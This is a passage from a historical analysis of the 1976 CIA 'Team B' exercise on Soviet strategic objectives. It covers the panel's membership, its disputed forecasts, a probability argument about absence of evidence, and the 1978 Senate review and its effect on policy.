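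Pipes maintained that the CIA, and not the Board, had recruited the panels. The Senate committee found that the Board's members had taken an active part in the selection. Pipes took only two people, Vogt and Welch, from the CIA's list of candidates for his own panel, and put forward nine names himself, of which the CIA rejected two. The members were:

| Member | Position on the panel | Background |
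|---|---|---|
| Richard Pipes | Leader | Historian of Russia, Harvard |
| William Van Cleave | Associate | Strategic expert, University of Southern California; former delegate to the SALT I arms talks |
| Daniel Graham | Associate | Retired general; former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Thomas Wolfe | Associate | Specialist on Soviet military doctrine, RAND Corporation |
| John Vogt | Associate | Retired commander of US Air Forces in Europe |
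| Foy Kohler | Adviser | Former ambassador to Moscow |
| Paul Nitze | Adviser | Former Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| Seymour Weiss | Adviser | Ambassador; former head of the State Department's politico-military bureau |
| Jasper Welch | Adviser | Serving Air Force general and missile specialist |
| Paul Wolfowitz | Adviser | Official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency |

Graham was the general who had tried out devil's advocates for Colby in 1974. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) openly states in its introduction that the organisers deliberately chose analysts known for "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies' consensus. It describes the panel's task as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimators believed. Nobody convened a fourth panel to test whether Soviet aims were less ambitious than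 the estimators believed.

Team B's members also said that they had tried to look at the evidence objectively. At their first meeting, however, they had agreed to write a "lawyer's brief", according to the minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). A lawyer's brief is useful to a judge who also hears from a lawyer on the other side, but the A Team's job was to give the President a balanced estimate, so only Team B was arguing a case. Calvert's point about habitual critics also applied to the panel.

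The minutes date that meeting to 18 August, a week earlier than Pipes remembered. The members agreed there that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, for example that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. The staff ordered the basic library of documents only after the meeting, and it was due the following Monday. Several members had worked with such estimates for years and so had some basis for this judgment, but the group had settled part of the verdict before starting its review.

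The panel had twelve weeks, and most members offered one to three days a week. In their report they admitted that they had had too little time and that the product had suffered. Their briefers included Sherman Kent, who had led the Board of National Estimates for fifteen years. They also argued among themselves. In September Graham said that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit, and Vogt replied that the Soviets would rather avoid war. Pipes recalled that the final part went through so many drafts that the panel considered separate majority and minority statements.

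John Paisley, a retired CIA official, supplied the panel's documents and monitored it for the agency. Through him, the CIA asked the members not to engage in "recriminations" over past estimates. They refused, arguing that an alternative estimate would be useless if the CIA returned to its old methods the following year, and Galvin agreed. As a result, the panel spent much of its effort on earlier estimates, although the Board and Bush had agreed that it would produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

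### The technical panels

Members of all three panels met on 9 September to compare progress. Roland Herbst, reporting for the missile-accuracy panel, said that the Soviet Union had designed its four newest missiles to be highly accurate. Nobody could work out their actual accuracy from the design, because it depended on the quality of the guidance instruments. His panel believed the instruments were better than the estimators thought, but he acknowledged having no data on the guidance systems of two of the missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. He also said the Soviet Union had the advantage of testing its missiles from operational silos, which the United States did not do.

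Charles Lerch and Jim Drake, speaking for the air-defence panel, thought that the B-52 and its planned successor, the B-1, would have great difficulty getting through Soviet defences. Drake said the defences could probably reduce the attacking force to about 10 to 15 per cent of its original size. But the two men also reported contrary evidence. The Soviet Union practised less against low-flying aircraft than they would have expected, though Lerch noted that such exercises were increasing. Analysts had identified only a small number of the defence posts, though more could exist. Both men said there was too much data to evaluate in the time available.

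These were working views, and the panels still had about two months left. The Senate committee judged the panels' discussions with the agencies the most rewarding part of the exercise. It found give-and-take in them and a clearly constructive contribution from the panels. The agencies at first contested the accuracy panel's conclusions, but their estimates after 1976 generally put the typical miss of the new multiple-warhead missiles at about 400 metres instead of 470. By the cube rule, that is an increase of about 60 per cent in explosive effect. The estimate had moved in the Board's direction, but by far less than the tenfold difference in Anderson's letter.

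The Soviet objectives panel made some useful technical criticisms, but the committee found little give-and-take about the broader issues. The members' gloomy opinions cannot fully explain this, since the technical panels also thought the estimators had underrated the Soviet threat. The accuracy panel and the agencies could at least agree that better data on Soviet guidance systems would settle their dispute. Pipes and his colleagues on the objectives panel argued that the estimators did not understand how Soviet leaders thought. No missile test could settle that, and the estimators could not concede it without admitting that they had done their job badly for years.

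### Confrontations and leaks

The A Team and the panels exchanged drafts in late October and met formally three times. The confrontation over Soviet objectives took place at CIA headquarters on 5 November, in a room full of spectators. Howard Stoertz, the officer in charge of the estimate, sat at the back and let his junior staff begin. Pipes wrote that some of them were barely out of graduate school, and they faced generals, professors and former senior officials. The A Team's first speaker had hardly started when a panel member asked him a question he could not answer, and he sat with his mouth open until Stoertz stepped in.

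Pipes enjoyed telling this story, but the Senate committee also criticised the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents, when Cherne's rules had called for a discussion between peers. The encounter was a poor test of the evidence, because an analyst who freezes in front of a general may still be right about Soviet missiles.

On 2 December Pipes and the head of the A Team presented their findings to the Board. Pipes was astonished that the estimate now agreed with his panel on all the essential points, and he suspected that Bush had ordered the revision. Bush signed the estimate on 21 December, after the four teams had summarised their work for intelligence officers.

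The exercise had leaked before the teams met to argue. William Beecher described the objectives panel's work and named some of its members in the Boston Globe on 20 October. On 2 December the panel's members discussed how to make their report public, because the CIA had refused to declassify it. Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would misrepresent the report and discredit the panel. Pipes suggested that Bush and the Board issue a short official statement, but they refused.

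David Binder of the New York Times had been pursuing the story since the autumn. By late December he had spoken to Bush, and Pipes gave him a hurried interview at Washington's National Airport. Binder's article appeared on the front page on 26 December, under the headline "New CIA Estimate Finds Soviet Seeks Superiority in Arms". The Senate committee could not determine who was responsible for the leaks, but it rejected a claim in the article that the panel had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees".

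## What Team B said about Soviet intentions, and how its claims turned out

Team B devoted most of its fifty-odd-page report to the estimators' mistakes and only seven pages to its own account of Soviet aims. It argued that the estimators had misunderstood why the Soviet Union was building strategic weapons, and so had kept underestimating how many it would build and what it might do with them. In February 1977, after rereading the estimates since 1960, a division of the Director's staff drafted a review of these charges, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977). Because the reviewers worked for the institution under attack, the points they conceded to Team B are stronger evidence than their objections.

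### The criticisms of the estimates

Intelligence officers call photographs, intercepted signals and other measured facts hard data. Doctrine, speeches, military journals and most agents' reports are soft data, because somebody has to interpret them. Team B complained that the agencies had spent more effort on each type of Soviet ICBM than on why the Soviet Union wanted such a force. The panel argued that analysts cannot avoid that question, because they need some idea of a weapon's purpose before they can tell readers what it means. Pipes later used the example of a knife, which gives a chef and the leader of a street gang the same capability for different purposes.

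The staff agreed that the agencies had let the study of soft data lapse in the late 1960s. By 1976 the agencies had been rebuilding it for several years, partly because James Schlesinger and Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's specialist in comparing the two sides' forces, had pressed for it. But skilled analysts were scarce, and officials kept asking for hard facts.

Team B thought mirror-imaging was perhaps the gravest flaw in the estimates. Analysts fall back on it when they never ask openly what Soviet leaders want. Pipes described two ways of guessing at another person's motives. You can ask what he is likely to be thinking, given everything you know about him, or why you would do the same thing in his place. The second, mirror-imaging, is easier because it takes no knowledge of a foreign culture, and an analyst can do it without noticing.

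The most important case concerned nuclear war. Since the 1960s American officials had planned around mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if each can still destroy the other after being struck first. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense for most of that decade, defined the damage needed to deter an attack as the loss of between a fifth and a third of the Soviet population and at least half of Soviet industry. He judged that 1,000 ICBMs, 41 submarines and 600 bombers could do that much damage, and on this reasoning additional weapons were of little use.

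Team B charged that the estimators had assumed Soviet leaders reasoned as Americans did. The estimates described a Soviet Union that wanted a secure deterrent, was building it mainly in response to American programmes, and would gladly move money to its civilian economy once it had caught up. The panel blamed this picture on American habits of mind, formed partly by a business culture that treats war as an aberration and a long history of safety behind two oceans.

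The staff wrote that the charge of mirror-imaging was "sustained". Soviet strategists had toyed with assured destruction under Khrushchev but dropped it in the mid-1960s for more traditional doctrine, and the soft data available at the time would have shown this. The Soviet rocket forces had grown out of the artillery. If estimators had taken that seriously, they would have been more ready to expect the Soviet Union to want more missiles than the United States had, instead of the same number.

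Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator and arms negotiator, criticised the same forecasts for a different reason in his chapter of the CIA's *Watching the Bear*. The estimators of the 1960s knew that a few hundred protected missiles would be enough to deter an attack, and that the United States, which was mainly interested in deterrence, had still decided to build more than 1,000. If they had assumed that Soviet leaders would behave as American leaders just had, they would have forecast the build-up. Instead they assumed that the Soviet Union would follow an American theory of how many missiles are enough, which the United States itself had not followed. Estimators can therefore sometimes predict an adversary's behaviour from their own country's, provided they use what their country did.

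Team B also objected that the estimators assessed each weapon in isolation, found that no single one would change the balance, and so missed their combined effect. In 1970, for example, the estimators had dropped the missiles and bombers aimed at Europe and China from the estimate of strategic forces, although Soviet planners treated all their nuclear forces as a single force. The staff thought this criticism was valid. The agencies wrote separate estimates of naval, ground and rocket forces because officials wanted them every year, while the State Department and the National Security Council staff had shown no interest in the agencies' views on Soviet policy as a whole.

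An NIE is not supposed to compare the two sides' forces, but the panel pointed out that the estimators did so anyway, without showing their analysis. The staff checked several recent estimates and found reasonable support for about half of these comparisons. In 1975 the estimators wrote that, throughout the next ten years, Soviet leaders would expect most American bombers on alert to survive an attack by submarine missiles. They had not analysed how little warning a Soviet attack could give the bombers. But for the threat to American missile silos, they had calculated how many Soviet warheads could be aimed at each one.

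Team B's most serious accusation was that the estimators had played down the Soviet build-up to suit American policy. It traced how they had treated Soviet anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences, which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. In 1967 the estimators wrote that the cost of such defences would force difficult choices on Soviet leaders. They muted this argument in 1968 and had dropped it by 1971, while American officials were arguing about their own ABM system and negotiating the 1972 treaty that limited both sides' defences. Team B saw a "strong circumstantial case" of political influence. But the prospect of a treaty was also a legitimate reason to revise a forecast of Soviet spending on missile defence, and the staff found the accusation difficult to accept.

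The political interference that Garthoff documents pushed the estimates toward a larger Soviet threat, not a smaller one. In 1969 Henry Kissinger asked the Director, Richard Helms, to reconsider a finding that a new version of a Soviet missile did not carry several independently aimed warheads. The finding contradicted a public statement by Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense. Helms had the wording revised but kept the finding. A few months later Laird's office objected to a paragraph in which the estimators said that Soviet leaders would not consider it feasible to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation, and Helms deleted it.

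### Team B's account of Soviet aims

Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. In its view, they hoped to avoid one, but thought the best way to paralyse American nuclear forces was to ensure that the Soviet Union would come out ahead in any exchange. They would strike first if war seemed imminent. Team B also argued that a strong enough nuclear force would let them use their large conventional armies and political influence more freely, with the ultimate aim of "global Soviet hegemony".

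The panel regarded Soviet caution as temporary. Soviet writers called the overall balance of military, economic, political and social strength between two sides the "correlation of forces". According to Team B, Communist doctrine required leaders to be careful when this balance was against them and to press their advantage when it was in their favour. The panel expected strength to make the Soviet Union bolder, whereas the estimators had supposed that equality would reassure it. The panel thought a threat might peak "in 1980 to 1983", and that within ten years Soviet leaders might well expect to be strong enough to challenge vital Western interests directly.

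The panel gave no probabilities for these claims. It declined to judge whether the Soviet Union would achieve its aims, and it admitted there was a great deal of evidence of Soviet difficulties. It also said it was not comparing the two sides' forces, although describing a threat that peaks between 1980 and 1983 implies such a comparison for those years.

The staff had hoped for a logical and well-documented alternative based on the same evidence as the estimates, but they wrote that the one they got was "asserted, not documented". They did not claim to have a better account, because they thought nobody in the agencies had done the necessary analysis of Soviet policy.

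The staff did not mention a weakness in how the panel read evidence. When Soviet leaders spoke aggressively to their own officials, Team B reasonably took them at their word, because subordinates have to act on such statements. But when Soviet spokesmen told Westerners that nobody could win a nuclear war, the panel assumed they were trying to influence foreign opinion, and it attributed Soviet restraint in past crises to military weakness. Under these rules, a cautious Soviet leadership would have looked much the same to the panel as one that was waiting for its chance.

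The panel also overstated its case on Soviet doctrine. It wrote that there was no evidence, in Soviet writings or actions, that Soviet leaders had accepted mutual assured destruction or anything that followed from it. Garthoff calls this statement demonstrably untrue. A few lines later the panel conceded that Khrushchev and various spokesmen after him had appeared to accept mutual deterrence as a fact. The panel's narrower claim, that Soviet military thinkers had since turned away from the idea, was defensible, and the staff accepted it.

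### The forecasts

Team B made some of its most checkable claims about the Backfire, a new Soviet medium bomber. The agencies disagreed about whether the Soviet Union meant to use it only against Europe and China or also against the United States. Most of them thought it could fly about 2,800 nautical miles and return without refuelling, while a recent CIA analysis put the figure between 1,850 and 2,100. The panel thought this dispute made no practical difference, because all the Backfires that analysts had seen carried refuelling equipment. Two refuellings would take even the shortest-range version beyond 3,000 miles. The panel added that the United States counted its own FB-111 as a strategic bomber, although its range was shorter than any of the estimates for the Backfire.

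That was a reasonable argument about what the bomber could do. The panel based its argument about what the Soviet Union intended on numbers. It expected perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984, which together with a smaller new bomber, the Fencer, seemed too many for Europe and China alone. It fairly listed the evidence against its view, including the lack of a large tanker fleet and the short practice flights. According to Garthoff, there were 235 Backfires in 1984, less than half the panel's forecast, and the Soviet air force trained and deployed them for Europe and Asia.

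Team B made a similar mistake about mobile missiles. The SS-20, a missile for targets in Europe and Asia, shared its first two stages with the intercontinental SS-16, so Soviet engineers could have converted an SS-20 into an SS-16 by adding a third stage. Nobody in the agencies disputed this. Team B also predicted that the SS-16 programme would "continue apace" and that the Soviet Union would keep hiding how many parts it made. Garthoff writes that the Soviet Union never deployed the SS-16 and converted no SS-20s. The panel had turned a sound estimate of what the Soviet Union could do into an estimate of what it was likely to do, without any further evidence about what Soviet leaders wanted.

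Civil defence was the panel's best evidence that Soviet leaders did not accept mutual destruction, since they were building shelters and training people to evacuate cities. Team B described the Soviet goal as fewer than 10 million casualties in a nuclear war, and saw no reason why the Soviet Union should fail to hold its losses to an acceptable level if the work continued. CIA analysts later calculated the immediate casualties under three sets of conditions, which Garthoff reports:

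| Soviet preparation | Casualties | Of whom killed |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | About 120 million | 85 million |
| City shelters fully occupied | About 100 million | 60 million |
| Shelters occupied and cities evacuated | 40 million | 15 million |

In the most favourable case, the Soviet Union would have suffered four times as many casualties as its goal allowed. These calculations are hypothetical and depend on assumptions about the American attack. But the panel was right that the agencies had neglected Soviet civil defence. In 1976 the estimators admitted that the programme was larger and better developed than they had thought. The staff attributed the neglect partly to mirror-imaging, because many American officials considered civil defence useless.

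Team B also denied that the Soviet economy limited the build-up. The panel wrote that the military had almost first claim on resources, and that Soviet strategic forces had yet to show "any constraining effect of civil economy competition". In fact, Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. The CIA made the same mistake at first, estimating that spending grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year from 1976. In 1982 its analysts cut the figure to about 2 per cent and found almost no growth in weapons purchases. Over six years, spending would rise by about 30 per cent at 4.5 per cent a year, but by only about 13 per cent at 2 per cent a year.

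The new figures did not show why spending had slowed. The panel had allowed for technical and production limits, so it could have been right that Soviet consumers had little claim on resources but wrong that the build-up was relentless. It had also relied on what it called a "large and expanding" national output. The historian Marc Trachtenberg recounts Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's charge that the agencies had misinformed presidents for thirty years about the size and growth of the Soviet economy. If Moynihan was right, the panel had adopted one of the CIA's errors without noticing.

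Directed-energy weapons are lasers and beams of charged particles that might one day destroy missiles or satellites. Team B said the Soviet research effort was "difficult to overestimate", and Garthoff replied that this description was itself an overestimate. The panel acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether such weapons would work, but it inferred from the money and effort going into the research that Soviet leaders expected success sooner than Americans did. Heavy spending is some evidence that a government hopes for success, but much weaker evidence that success is near.

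Team B's history of the estimates was better than its forecasts. Estimators had underestimated the Soviet build-up of the 1960s, and Team B assumed that they were still underestimating Soviet forces in 1976, when they had already begun to overestimate them. Garthoff cites a 1989 CIA review showing that in every year from 1974 to 1986 the estimators expected the Soviet Union to modernise its strategic forces faster than it did. In the 1975 estimate they expected it to replace 94 per cent of its old heavy bombers by 1985, and it replaced about 15 per cent. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Releases Secret Cold War Documents About Soviets* reports that Gerald Haines, the CIA's chief historian, agreed that the overestimates continued into the 1980s.

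### The missing anti-submarine system

American missile submarines were the hardest part of the deterrent to attack, because nobody could reliably find them in the open ocean. Navies usually track submarines by sound, but non-acoustic methods look for other traces, such as a disturbance in the earth's magnetic field or in the water behind the hull. In 1975 the estimators concluded that the Soviet Union had little potential to find and track American submarines in the open ocean over the next ten years. Team B replied that Soviet scientists had worked hard on non-acoustic methods since the mid-1960s and that American analysts did not understand the technology well enough to be so confident. This was a fair objection, because the estimators had admitted large gaps in their information.

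The panel wrote that, given the resources committed, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed some non-acoustic systems and would deploy more in the next few years. The panel treated the failure to find a system as a reason to suspect that one existed.

The rules of probability allow this only in unusual circumstances. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a hidden system exists. If it exists, there is a 50 per cent chance that American intelligence will have seen no trace of it. If it does not exist, there will certainly be no trace to see. Out of 100 such situations, the system exists in 10, and the analyst sees nothing in 5 of those. He also sees nothing in the 90 where there is no system. The system therefore exists in 5 of the 95 situations where he sees nothing, so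 seeing nothing has cut the probability roughly in half, from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions.

| Situation | Probability before looking | Chance of seeing nothing if the system exists | Chance of seeing nothing if it does not | Probability after seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% | 50% | 100% | 5% |
| Perfect concealment | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
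| Silence is itself surprising | 10% | 50% | 20% | 22% |
| Heavy spending raises the starting figure | 30% | 50% | 100% | 18% |

Seeing no evidence of the system raises the probability that it exists only if analysts are more likely to see nothing when it exists than when it does not. Even perfect concealment would leave the probability unchanged unless the lack of evidence would be surprising without the system. Suppose Soviet scientists had published freely for years about submarine wakes and then all stopped at once. If their government would hide successful work but let unsuccessful work continue in the open, the sudden silence would be a reason for suspicion. Team B described no such silence, and insisted that there was a substantial body of intelligence about continuing Soviet research.

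A defender of the panel could say that its members were arguing from Soviet spending. Heavy spending might reasonably raise an analyst's starting estimate from 10 to 30 per cent, and seeing no system would then lower it to about 18 per cent, which is still above 10. But the spending would account for all of the increase, since the missing system lowered the estimate. He would also have to consider the more mundane possibility that the Soviet Union was spending so much because the problem was very hard.

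Garthoff writes that the threat to the submarines never arose. The staff had already rejected the suggestion that the estimators were mirror-imaging in this case, finding that they had discussed the differences between Soviet and American methods and reached their conclusion by analysis. The panel's proposal that neutral scientists review all the evidence, much of which the Navy kept under strict control, was better than its inference.

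### What former Soviet officials revealed

The two sides in the later argument over Team B have mostly judged different things. Garthoff concluded that "virtually all" of the panel's criticisms had proved wrong, and that its errors on specific points always made the Soviet threat look larger. He may have been biased, since he wrote in a CIA publication and had worked on the arms agreements that the panel distrusted, but the count of Backfire bombers does not depend on his views.

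In March 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, took the opposite view and praised Team B for identifying pitfalls such as mirror-imaging, which it believes still distort American assessments of adversaries. It did not discuss Team B's forecasts. It reprinted parts of Team B's report but left out the sentence in which the members said the organisers had picked them for their sombre views.

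Since the Soviet collapse, interviews with former Soviet officials have given both sides some support. The interviews, now declassified, were part of a study sponsored by Andrew Marshall, who had also briefed Team B in 1976. According to History News Network, the study found that American officials had come to underestimate the chance that the Soviet Union would strike first in a crisis. An American move might therefore have provoked a nuclear attack that Washington did not expect. On this point Team B was closer to the truth than the estimators it criticised.

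The same study contradicted the panel about the reason for the build-up. It found that the Soviet arms industry had done more than the high command to drive up the number of weapons, and that American analysts had exaggerated how aggressive Soviet intentions were because they underestimated the industry's influence. Team B had described the Soviet state as a "giant conglomerate" run by a single group of men, so its members took the number of missiles as a guide to what those men wanted. They knew that heavy industry had its own spokesmen in Soviet budget disputes, but they mentioned this only to show that consumers had little influence. An analyst who mirror-imaged, by assuming that Soviet arms makers pushed their products much as American ones do, would have been right about the industry's influence.

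The interviews are recollections, and former officials had reasons to present their country as less aggressive than it was. But they also disclosed its readiness to strike first, which was unflattering and makes their accounts more believable. Garthoff concedes that the debate over whether Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war still cannot be fully resolved, but he knows of no evidence that they ever believed it. In 1980, at the start of the period when Team B thought the threat might peak, the United States had 9,200 strategic warheads and bombs and the Soviet Union had 6,000. Team B preferred to compare the weight of warheads that each side's missiles could carry, and by that measure the Soviet Union was far ahead.

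In 1981 Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented alert for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a surprise nuclear attack, and the alarm peaked in late 1983. Team B had argued that insecurity played a much smaller part in Russian thinking than Americans supposed, and that growing strength would make Soviet leaders bolder. But in the years it had singled out, those leaders were watching for an attack. The Soviet Union was dangerous then largely because they were afraid. They planned to strike first if war seemed imminent, so a false alarm could have been catastrophic.

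## The 1978 Senate review and Team B's effect on policy

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* on 16 February 1978, when most of Team B's forecasts still had years to run. The committee's staff had read the documents, reviewed the estimates since 1959, interviewed people on both sides, and let some of Team B's members comment on a draft. The committee declined to judge who was right about the Soviet Union and said it would deal mainly with procedure.

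### The findings and recommendations

The committee thought that PFIAB, the board that had requested the exercise, had been right to want outside experts, and that earlier estimates would have benefited from their criticism. It accepted some of Team B's points, especially on technical questions. Its main objection was that the Board and George Bush had drawn the objectives panel from "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", which made the outcome "predetermined". It also objected that the exercise had wrongly portrayed the agencies as doves, when their analysts held a broad range of views.

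The committee also criticized the official estimate. It said the discussion of Soviet objectives was too brief to be useful, partly because senior readers preferred a narrow paper. Both sides had concentrated on weapons and ignored events elsewhere that neither superpower controlled. The agencies often gave most attention to a nuclear attack, the least likely Soviet action, and less to what Soviet leaders might do short of one. Team B had also complained that the estimators neglected Soviet intentions.

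The committee wanted outsiders to keep criticising estimates, but in more closely supervised expert groups that were "broadly representative in character". It proposed replacing the individual National Intelligence Officers with a group of estimators working together, and producing separate net assessments of the two sides' forces. It also thought policymakers should choose the questions without influencing the answers.

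The Senate review also asked estimators to state their disagreements openly, with the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind each view. It wanted them to point out where an estimate departed from earlier ones, including any change in probabilities and any finding that made an old estimate false. The low forecasts of the 1960s show why this would help. A single low forecast could pass for an ordinary miss, and only a reader who compared several would have noticed that they all missed in the same direction.

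It is less certain that a balanced panel would have done better on Soviet objectives. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* (2007), a profile hostile to Team B, quotes the arms control official Paul Warnke, who thought that no independent analysis of objectives should have been expected to produce useful results, and that choosing only alarmists made the exercise futile. If Warnke was right, a balanced panel would have produced a range of opinions and no answer. But the President would at least have learned how wide the range was, which he could not learn from ten people chosen for their sombre views.

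### Three senators disagree

Three members added separate views to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report. Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, went further than the committee and called competitive analysis "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He concluded from the correspondence that the Board had called the estimates deficient because its members disagreed with them. He argued that the agencies did not need outsiders to produce dissent, since any department could already object to all or part of an estimate. He believed that a panel of people with known views and a mandate to argue one position had intimidated estimators with more balanced views.

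Hart saw value in worst-case analysis but did not want it to dominate the estimate. He thought the Director should tell the President both what an adversary might do and what the Director judged it likely to do. Hart also believed that the leaks had helped to justify new weapons. He wanted estimates to stay highly classified so that analysts could write them without fearing the political consequences. He also wanted the Director to regularly release whatever he safely could for public debate.

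George Carver had raised a similar suspicion inside the CIA. At a meeting in September 1975, he noted that the Board members pressing hardest for the exercise disagreed with some of the agencies' judgments. He said people could take their proposal as a request for another organisation that might reach conclusions closer to the members' own. Anne Hessing Cahn, a former Defense Department and arms control official who went to court to get the Team B documents, described his remarks in a 1993 article reprinted in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (1994).

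Wanting to change an estimate's conclusions is not improper in itself, since anyone who sincerely thought the estimate wrong would want to. Admiral Anderson's detailed letter about missile accuracy suggests that the Board did think it wrong. Hart's stronger evidence is that the organisers set up a panel to argue that Soviet aims were more ambitious than estimated, but none to argue that they were more modest.

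Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, saw nothing wrong with choosing panel members who disagreed with the estimators, because he thought the panel's main purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been so misleading. He suggested that anyone organising a similar panel in 1962 might have picked analysts who had doubted the missile gap. Competitive analysis was supposed to make consensus-seeking committees face the difficulties in arguments they had become comfortable with. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it unrepresentative. He preferred to judge a line of argument by how well it had predicted and explained recent events. By that standard, he thought the estimates of the previous dozen years had mostly failed and Team B's approach offered a chance of doing better.

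Moynihan's example of the missile gap weakens his argument. Analysts who doubted the gap were right about 1960. If they had rewritten the estimates in the same spirit in 1962, they would probably have lowered the forecasts shortly before the Soviet build-up that the estimators went on to miss. Critics chosen because they were right about the last mistake may keep correcting for it after it has ended, as Team B did when it attacked underestimates that had already turned into overestimates. Moynihan's standard also confuses explaining with predicting. Pipes and his colleagues wrote in 1976, so explaining the previous dozen years was not a great achievement.

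Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, attacked the committee's refusal to say who was right. He argued that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so comparing the quality of two estimates requires asking which is true. He also warned that a committee that refuses to judge the substance openly will end up judging it covertly. He judged that the estimators had lagged behind events for ten years. They had said that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles, then that it was unlikely to exceed that number by much, and then that it would not seek the ability to win a nuclear war. He left out short-range forecasts of launcher numbers because he thought they were almost certain to be correct.

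Wallop was right that the committee had been inconsistent. After promising not to judge the estimates, it wrote that both sides' papers could "be faulted on various substantive grounds", and it could not have called some of Team B's criticisms valid without a view about the facts. But he was wrong that nobody can judge a procedure separately from the substance. To tell whether a panel's outcome was predetermined, we can ask what its members would have written if Soviet aims had been modest. If they would have written much the same, their report gave the President little evidence about Soviet aims, even if it happened to be right. Wallop resented any hint that Pipes had written his conclusions before seeing the data, but the minutes of the panel's first meeting, which refer to a "lawyer's brief", give the hint some support.

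Being right once is also weak evidence of quality. Suppose one team answers 70 per cent of such questions correctly and a rival 50 per cent, independently of each other. The chance that only the better team is right is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 per cent, and the chance that only the worse team is right is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent. So when exactly one is right, it is the worse team 30 per cent of the time. A fair test needs many forecasts, picked before anyone knows the results. Wallop had listed failures picked afterwards. In February 1978 the committee could have scored the estimators' old forecasts, but Team B's were only fourteen months old. Its proposal that estimators record what had changed since earlier estimates would have made Wallop's kind of test much easier to run.

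Wallop himself wanted separate teams of analysts, each making the best case the evidence allowed. Taken literally, his proposal would have required the panel that nobody convened in 1976.

### Changes in the estimates

John Prados, a historian of national security, wrote the other 1993 article. He quotes the main text of the 1976 estimate, in which the estimators wrote that Soviet leaders were seeking forces that would leave them better placed than the United States if war came, and advantages visible enough to be politically useful. The head of the State Department's intelligence bureau objected that this exaggerated the threat, while George Keegan, the Air Force's intelligence chief, said it fell far short of the truth. The CIA had led the drafting but dissented from parts of the estimate, including the passages on the Backfire bomber and Soviet air defences. Prados thinks the Team B exercise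 emboldened the more alarmed dissenters, and that the effort to keep their support skewed the text. Bush told readers that the estimate's drafters had had the benefit of alternative views, but denied that Team B had pressured them.

*Breaking the ONE* (Pulcini, 2022) shows from archives of the Johnson, Nixon and Ford years that pressure to challenge intelligence estimates began long before Team B. In 1966 Henry Owen, the State Department's chief of policy planning, proposed that a group of inside and outside experts reconsider Soviet intentions. A White House staff member dismissed the idea as "another Gaither panel", referring to a 1957 committee that had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear forces. By 1969 several agencies were dissenting in the footnotes about Soviet missiles. In 1971 James Schlesinger, then a budget official, recommended more competition in interpreting evidence, and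 two years later William Colby abolished the Office of National Estimates, partly to make room for dissent. In the 1975 estimate, the drafters included an assessment of Soviet intentions and gave more space to disagreements.

Pulcini attributes the changes of 1975 partly to pressure from the Board. Team B's sponsors had therefore begun to change the estimates before any panel met, which makes the panel look less important, but not the campaign behind it. Some of the panel's arguments had also come from inside the agencies. In a CIA memorandum of 18 February 1977, a member of the Director's staff wrote that he would have signed Team B's report. He explained that he had written most of the Air Force footnotes that the panel cited with approval.

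The 1976 estimate also moved less towards Team B's view than Pipes believed when he judged that it agreed with his panel on all the essential points. Wallop, who admired the panel, complained that the estimators had mentioned the Soviet interest in winning wars but still measured both sides' forces by the standards of mutual assured destruction. The overestimates of Soviet modernisation that lasted until 1986 had begun in 1974, two years before the exercise. The wording of the estimates did change between 1974 and 1976, but Team B can account for only part of that change.

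Team B's effects on procedure were mixed. The National Security Council discussed the panel's criticisms in January 1977, and the agencies considered a new method that would use soft data to study Soviet "grand strategy". President Carter then disbanded the Board, which his administration thought prone to hawkish pressure. His Director of Central Intelligence, Stansfield Turner, created the National Intelligence Council to coordinate the estimates. The Senate committee had recommended more outside reviews, but according to Pulcini, its criticism prevented any repeat of the exercise.

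### The Committee on the Present Danger and the Reagan build-up

Cahn and Prados published their articles under the title "Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment". Cahn argued that the panels had supplied the "intellectual foundation" for the arms build-up that Carter began late in his term and Ronald Reagan accelerated, and for the fear of a "window of vulnerability". According to those who warned of the window, the Soviet Union would be able in the early 1980s to destroy America's nuclear deterrent with a fraction of its accurate missiles and threaten American cities with the rest, so the President would not dare to retaliate. Reagan used the phrase in his 1980 campaign.

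The panel's ideas reached the public largely through the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that campaigned against Carter's policies. Nitze, Pipes and Van Cleave were among its leaders. In July 1977 Pipes published the article "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War", and he later handled Soviet affairs on Reagan's National Security Council staff. Nitze and many others from the group also joined the administration.

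But the dates make it unlikely that the group got its ideas from Team B. Nitze and four others agreed over lunch in March 1976 to found it, and within a month were circulating a draft of its first statement. Bush did not approve the exercise until 26 May. The group published its statement nine days after the November election, while Pipes's panel was still finishing its report. The exercise probably gave the group authority, since its leading members could then say they had seen the secret evidence.

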